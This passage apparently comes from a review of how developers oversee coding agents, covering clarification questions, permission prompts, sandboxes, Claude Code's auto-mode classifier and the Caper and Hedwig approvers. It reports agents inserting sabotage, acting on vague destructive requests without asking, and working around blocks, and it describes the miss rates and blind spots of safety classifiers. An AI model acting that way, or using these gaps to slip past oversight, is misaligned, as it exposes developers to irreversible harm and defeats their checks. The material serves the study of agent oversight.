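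An explanation can also make people trust a tool more without making them better at judging it. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that people thought an AI reviewer was most reliable when its explanations were highlighted next to the code. Explanations in separate comments made no significant difference compared with no explanation. Better presentation is useful if it helps people check the reasoning, but a clear explanation of a wrong conclusion could increase trust just as much.

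*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed researchers who program and found almost no link between how confident they were in their checking and how many ways they checked. Those who trusted the AI tool more were also more confident in their checking. In the Rasoi study, 10 of the 12 developers said the maps made them more confident in their understanding of the code, but nobody tested whether they understood it better.

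Long and colleagues cite a direct test of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that an agent had inserted into the code. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code, so a tool can display the right information and still fail if people don't act on it.

A fair test of a new view would give reviewers a mix of sound and faulty changes, without telling them how many were faulty. Each reviewer would check some changes with the view and others without it, with the same amount of time for each. The researchers would then count both the faults reviewers found and the sound changes they wrongly rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the first count alone.

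Some of the faults should be missing from the tool's summary, as the order file was. If reviewers using the tool find more of the faults that the summary mentions but fewer of those it leaves out, they are relying on the summary instead of inspecting the work. The researchers should also ask how confident people are in each decision. If reviewers find five of ten faults both with and without the tool, but their confidence rises from 60% to 80% when they use it, the tool has made them more confident but no more accurate.

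Such a study needs more data than most evaluations of these tools have collected so far. Researchers would need about 170 reviews of faulty changes with the tool and another 170 without it to reliably detect an improvement from 50% to 65% of faults found. If each person reviewed ten faulty changes, that would take 34 people, or somewhat more if some were much better reviewers than others.

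## Tools that decide when to ask the developer

A dashboard can show that an agent is waiting for an answer, but something else has to decide when the agent should ask. Questions interrupt the developer, but an agent that doesn't ask may make a wrong assumption and create work that has to be undone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, but almost all instructions are somewhat ambiguous.

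### The cost of asking and the cost of assuming

Suppose the agent working on the shop's vouchers can't tell whether gift cards should lower the price of an order. It can ask, or it can pick the likelier reading and carry on. The better choice depends on the chance *p* that the assumption is wrong, the time *L* it would take to find and undo the mistake, the time *c* that a question costs the developer, and the chance *q* that the developer's answer corrects a wrong assumption:

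```text
expected cost of assuming = p × L
expected cost of asking   = c + (1 − q) × p × L
```

Asking is cheaper when *q* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. The values below are invented, and each question costs three minutes:

| Question | Chance of a wrong assumption | Cost if wrong | Assume | Ask, if the answer corrects every mistake | Ask, if it corrects one in five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
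| What to call the test file | 30% | 1 min | 0.3 min | 3 min | 3.2 min |
| Whether gift cards lower the price | 25% | 40 min | 10 min | 3 min | 11 min |
| Which database to empty | 1% | 3,000 min | 30 min | 3 min | 27 min |

The database question is worth asking even though the agent is 99% likely to be right, because a mistake would waste 50 hours. The file name isn't worth a question, although the agent is often wrong about it. If the developer misreads most questions, asking about gift cards takes more time than it saves. Asking about the database still helps slightly, but most of the expected loss remains, so it would be better to keep the agent away from the live database.

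The formula treats each question separately, but one question can affect the next. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts. An unnecessary question may therefore also lower *q* for the questions that matter.

### Whether agents ask at the right moments

The simplest design leaves the decision to the agent. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the request for each task, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran without approval prompts.

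Vaguely described targets caused the most trouble. When the request named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. That rate fell to 8.6% when the description was at its vaguest and fitted several objects. Agents still acted on these vaguest requests in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the model and harness.

The possible damage, *L* in the formula, made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems. They did respond somewhat to *p*.

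How often agents asked depended on the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, possibly because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking. Some of these are small models that newer ones have since replaced, so current agents may do better.

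Instructing a model to ask about unclear requests works only if it can recognize them. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones. The user must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied which questions users can answer and which kinds of missing information most affect success. *SWE-Clar* (2026) instructs its agent to inspect the existing code first, then ask about one decision at a time instead of sending a general questionnaire.

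*Asking What Matters* and *SWE-Clar* both use simulated users, who don't lose their train of thought when an agent interrupts them. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) also assumes that every question gets a correct answer. Studies like these can show which questions improve the code, but not whether those questions are worth a real developer's time.

### Five roles for the user

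Most coding tools therefore don't let the agent alone decide when to ask the developer. Feng and colleagues describe how much a tool delegates by the role it leaves to the user. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, a consultant gives advice when the agent asks, an approver accepts or rejects risky steps, and an observer watches. Wu and colleagues used this scheme in an early version of their survey.

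The scheme is a useful reminder that an agent's autonomy depends on design choices as well as the model's capability. But people who tried out the survey found the five roles slow and hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale. A developer may also want different roles within one task. In the voucher change, they could be a consultant on gift cards, an approver for the database and an observer while the tests run.

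### Prompts and lists of allowed commands

Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When developers answer these prompts wrongly, they mostly allow too much. In Yan's simulation, people without a software background spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or only about eight seconds each, not counting the time it takes to get back to other work.

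A list of allowed commands removes some of these prompts. The harness compares each command with stored patterns, then allows it, blocks it or asks the developer. This is fast and predictable, but broad patterns allow too much, and patterns can't express many sensible rules.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, Claude Code's guidance files, with the tool's built-in controls. A control can use a pattern to block a particular command or folder, but the pattern can't inspect content, which a rule like "never commit secrets" requires. An automatic count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. Human annotators agreed with only about 35% of those matches, so the true share is probably below 10%.

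People also find it hard to settle permissions in advance. Yan had one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Other groups either approved every action themselves or had a model pass on only the doubtful ones. All 113 participants supervised the same actions, and the table counts those that went beyond the task as excessive:

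| | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts but let more excessive actions through. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they approved 133 when asked, and an "allow" rule permitted the other 15. The approval rate may be high partly because people who firmly opposed a kind of action could choose "never" and avoid the prompt. But the rule writers' overall blocking rate was also 20 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than that of people who were asked about every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

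Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Developers might also write better rules for commands they know well. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever command it runs. The operating system or a container enforces the limits, which usually cover certain folders and network addresses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex disables network access by default and that Claude Code's sandbox admits only approved domains. The agent can work within these limits without asking the developer. By default, Codex's automatic reviewer checks only requests to leave the workspace.

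If the shop's agent runs in a sandbox with no connection to the live database, a script that empties the order table can't delete real orders, even if nobody notices the danger in a prompt. But the sandbox's limits don't depend on what the developer wanted, so the agent can still delete an afternoon's unsaved work inside the project folder. The sandbox can also block legitimate work. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuration and some tasks need the network.

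### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without a check, as do commands that match the user's narrower rules. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because developers can review them with version control. The classifier checks other actions, including most shell commands and web requests.

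The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the verdict. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because a file or web page could contain an attacker's instructions. A quick check flags actions, erring on the side of blocking, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged ones. When the classifier blocks something, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the developer has to step in.

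Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Error | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocks a harmless action (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses an action the user hadn't authorised (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses an attempt to leak data (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check nearly eliminates unnecessary blocks but lets through about three times as many dangerous actions. It wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, or about one in a session of 300, and the agent can often work around the block. The 17% miss rate for dangerous actions is more worrying but less certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and the sample can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

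In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks of this kind.

Auto mode looks much better when compared with people. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, who had refused only 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved and let through only six that a tester had refused. Its success rate also stayed the same in longer sessions. However, these commands were plainly dangerous, and Anthropic's 52 real cases suggest that the classifier does worse when the user's wishes are unclear.

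Anthropic also used a model to review real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The review found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions, and the difference between them may partly reflect people choosing different modes for different work.

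Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Many developers therefore get an automatic check without choosing it, including those who would have read every prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Judging a command by its effects

Programmers often type `make clean` to delete temporary files, but each project's build file determines what the command deletes. In some projects, it could remove the source code.

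Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which runs each of an agent's commands before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, runs the command inside the container with the network switched off, and records any changed files, attempted connections and reads of passwords. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

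The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, and on 102 harmless versions with the same request and command:

| | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| No approval | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
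| Caper with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's approver could distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones when it had a report of their effects. Without the report, it could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds with the report, about the same as without it.

The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model to match the one in Caper, so they didn't test the version that Anthropic ships. They also built these tasks themselves, around harm that doesn't appear in the command. On 682 tasks from another team's benchmark, the gap was smaller, with harm in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it can't safely try out a payment or an email.

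### Autonomy that changes during the work

Allowlists and sandboxes stay the same until someone edits them, but a developer's trust in an agent may change within a day. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a prototype that adjusts how often it asks the developer. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at important milestones.

Hedwig enforces a developer's strict rules, such as a ban on editing certain files. For other actions, a statistical model combines 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, and whether the developer approved or refused similar changes before, into a score between 0 and 1. In the demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for later inspection, and those below 0.20 stopped for approval.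 Every decision by the developer adjusts the model's weights for that project.

No developers took part in the evaluation. The researchers invented a cautious and a permissive developer, trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions for each, and gave it two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions that described the same preferences. Another model judged which changes needed a check-in:

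| | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious developer | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both needed |
| Permissive developer | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig missed no necessary check-ins with the cautious developer but interrupted the permissive one four times unnecessarily. Each condition was run only once, so the result only illustrates the idea. The learning also may not work as intended. By the paper's own definition, training moved the weight on risky kinds of change towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and towards a check-in for the permissive one, when it should have done the reverse.

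A bigger problem is that approval doesn't always mean trust. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. In the evaluation, Hedwig treated an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Hedwig could therefore treat a tired developer who clicks through everything as one who trusts the agent, and remove checks just when that person had stopped paying attention. It partly guards against this by also recording how carefully people review changes and keeping some checks for trusted developers. Developers can also withdraw trust from one part of a project.

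### Bounded, observable and reversible

Wu and colleagues borrowed the words "bounded, observable and reversible" from a developer who would give an agent broad freedom on those terms. Of the 175 answers about granting more autonomy, 59% asked for at least one of the three. No design provides all of them:

| Design | Bounded | Observable | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | Only if the developer reads it | Shows the command, not its effects | No |
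| List of allowed commands | Only where a pattern fits | Allowed commands run without a prompt | No |
| Sandbox | Yes, at its borders | Not by itself | Only if the agent works on a copy |
| Auto mode | Mostly | Gives reasons for blocks | No |
| Caper | Mostly | Reports effects, but to a model | Yes, inside the container |
| Hedwig | Yes, for strict rules | Explains its check-ins | No |

Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them read the remaining ones more carefully. In Yan's study, the model nearly halved the number of prompts and still asked people about all seven excessive actions, but they approved slightly more of these than when they saw every action. The sessions were short, so fatigue may have had little time to build up. Claude Code users push back more on plans than on permission prompts, which suggests that what a tool asks about matters as well as how often it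 asks.

A tool can safely stop asking the developer for approval when something else prevents the harm or can undo it. For example, a sandbox protects the live database, and version control can reverse edits to saved code. A rule that allows every Python command stops the prompts without adding another safeguard. Auto mode does add one, which gives more protection to developers who had switched off all checks but may give less to those who read each request carefully.

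In the shop, the developer could let the agent work freely in a sandbox with a copy of the order table, and have it ask about gift cards before writing any code. Commands on the live database would still trigger a prompt, which should show both the command and how many orders it would delete. Wu and colleagues recommend previews like this, but no one has tested whether they improve decisions or only make people more confident.
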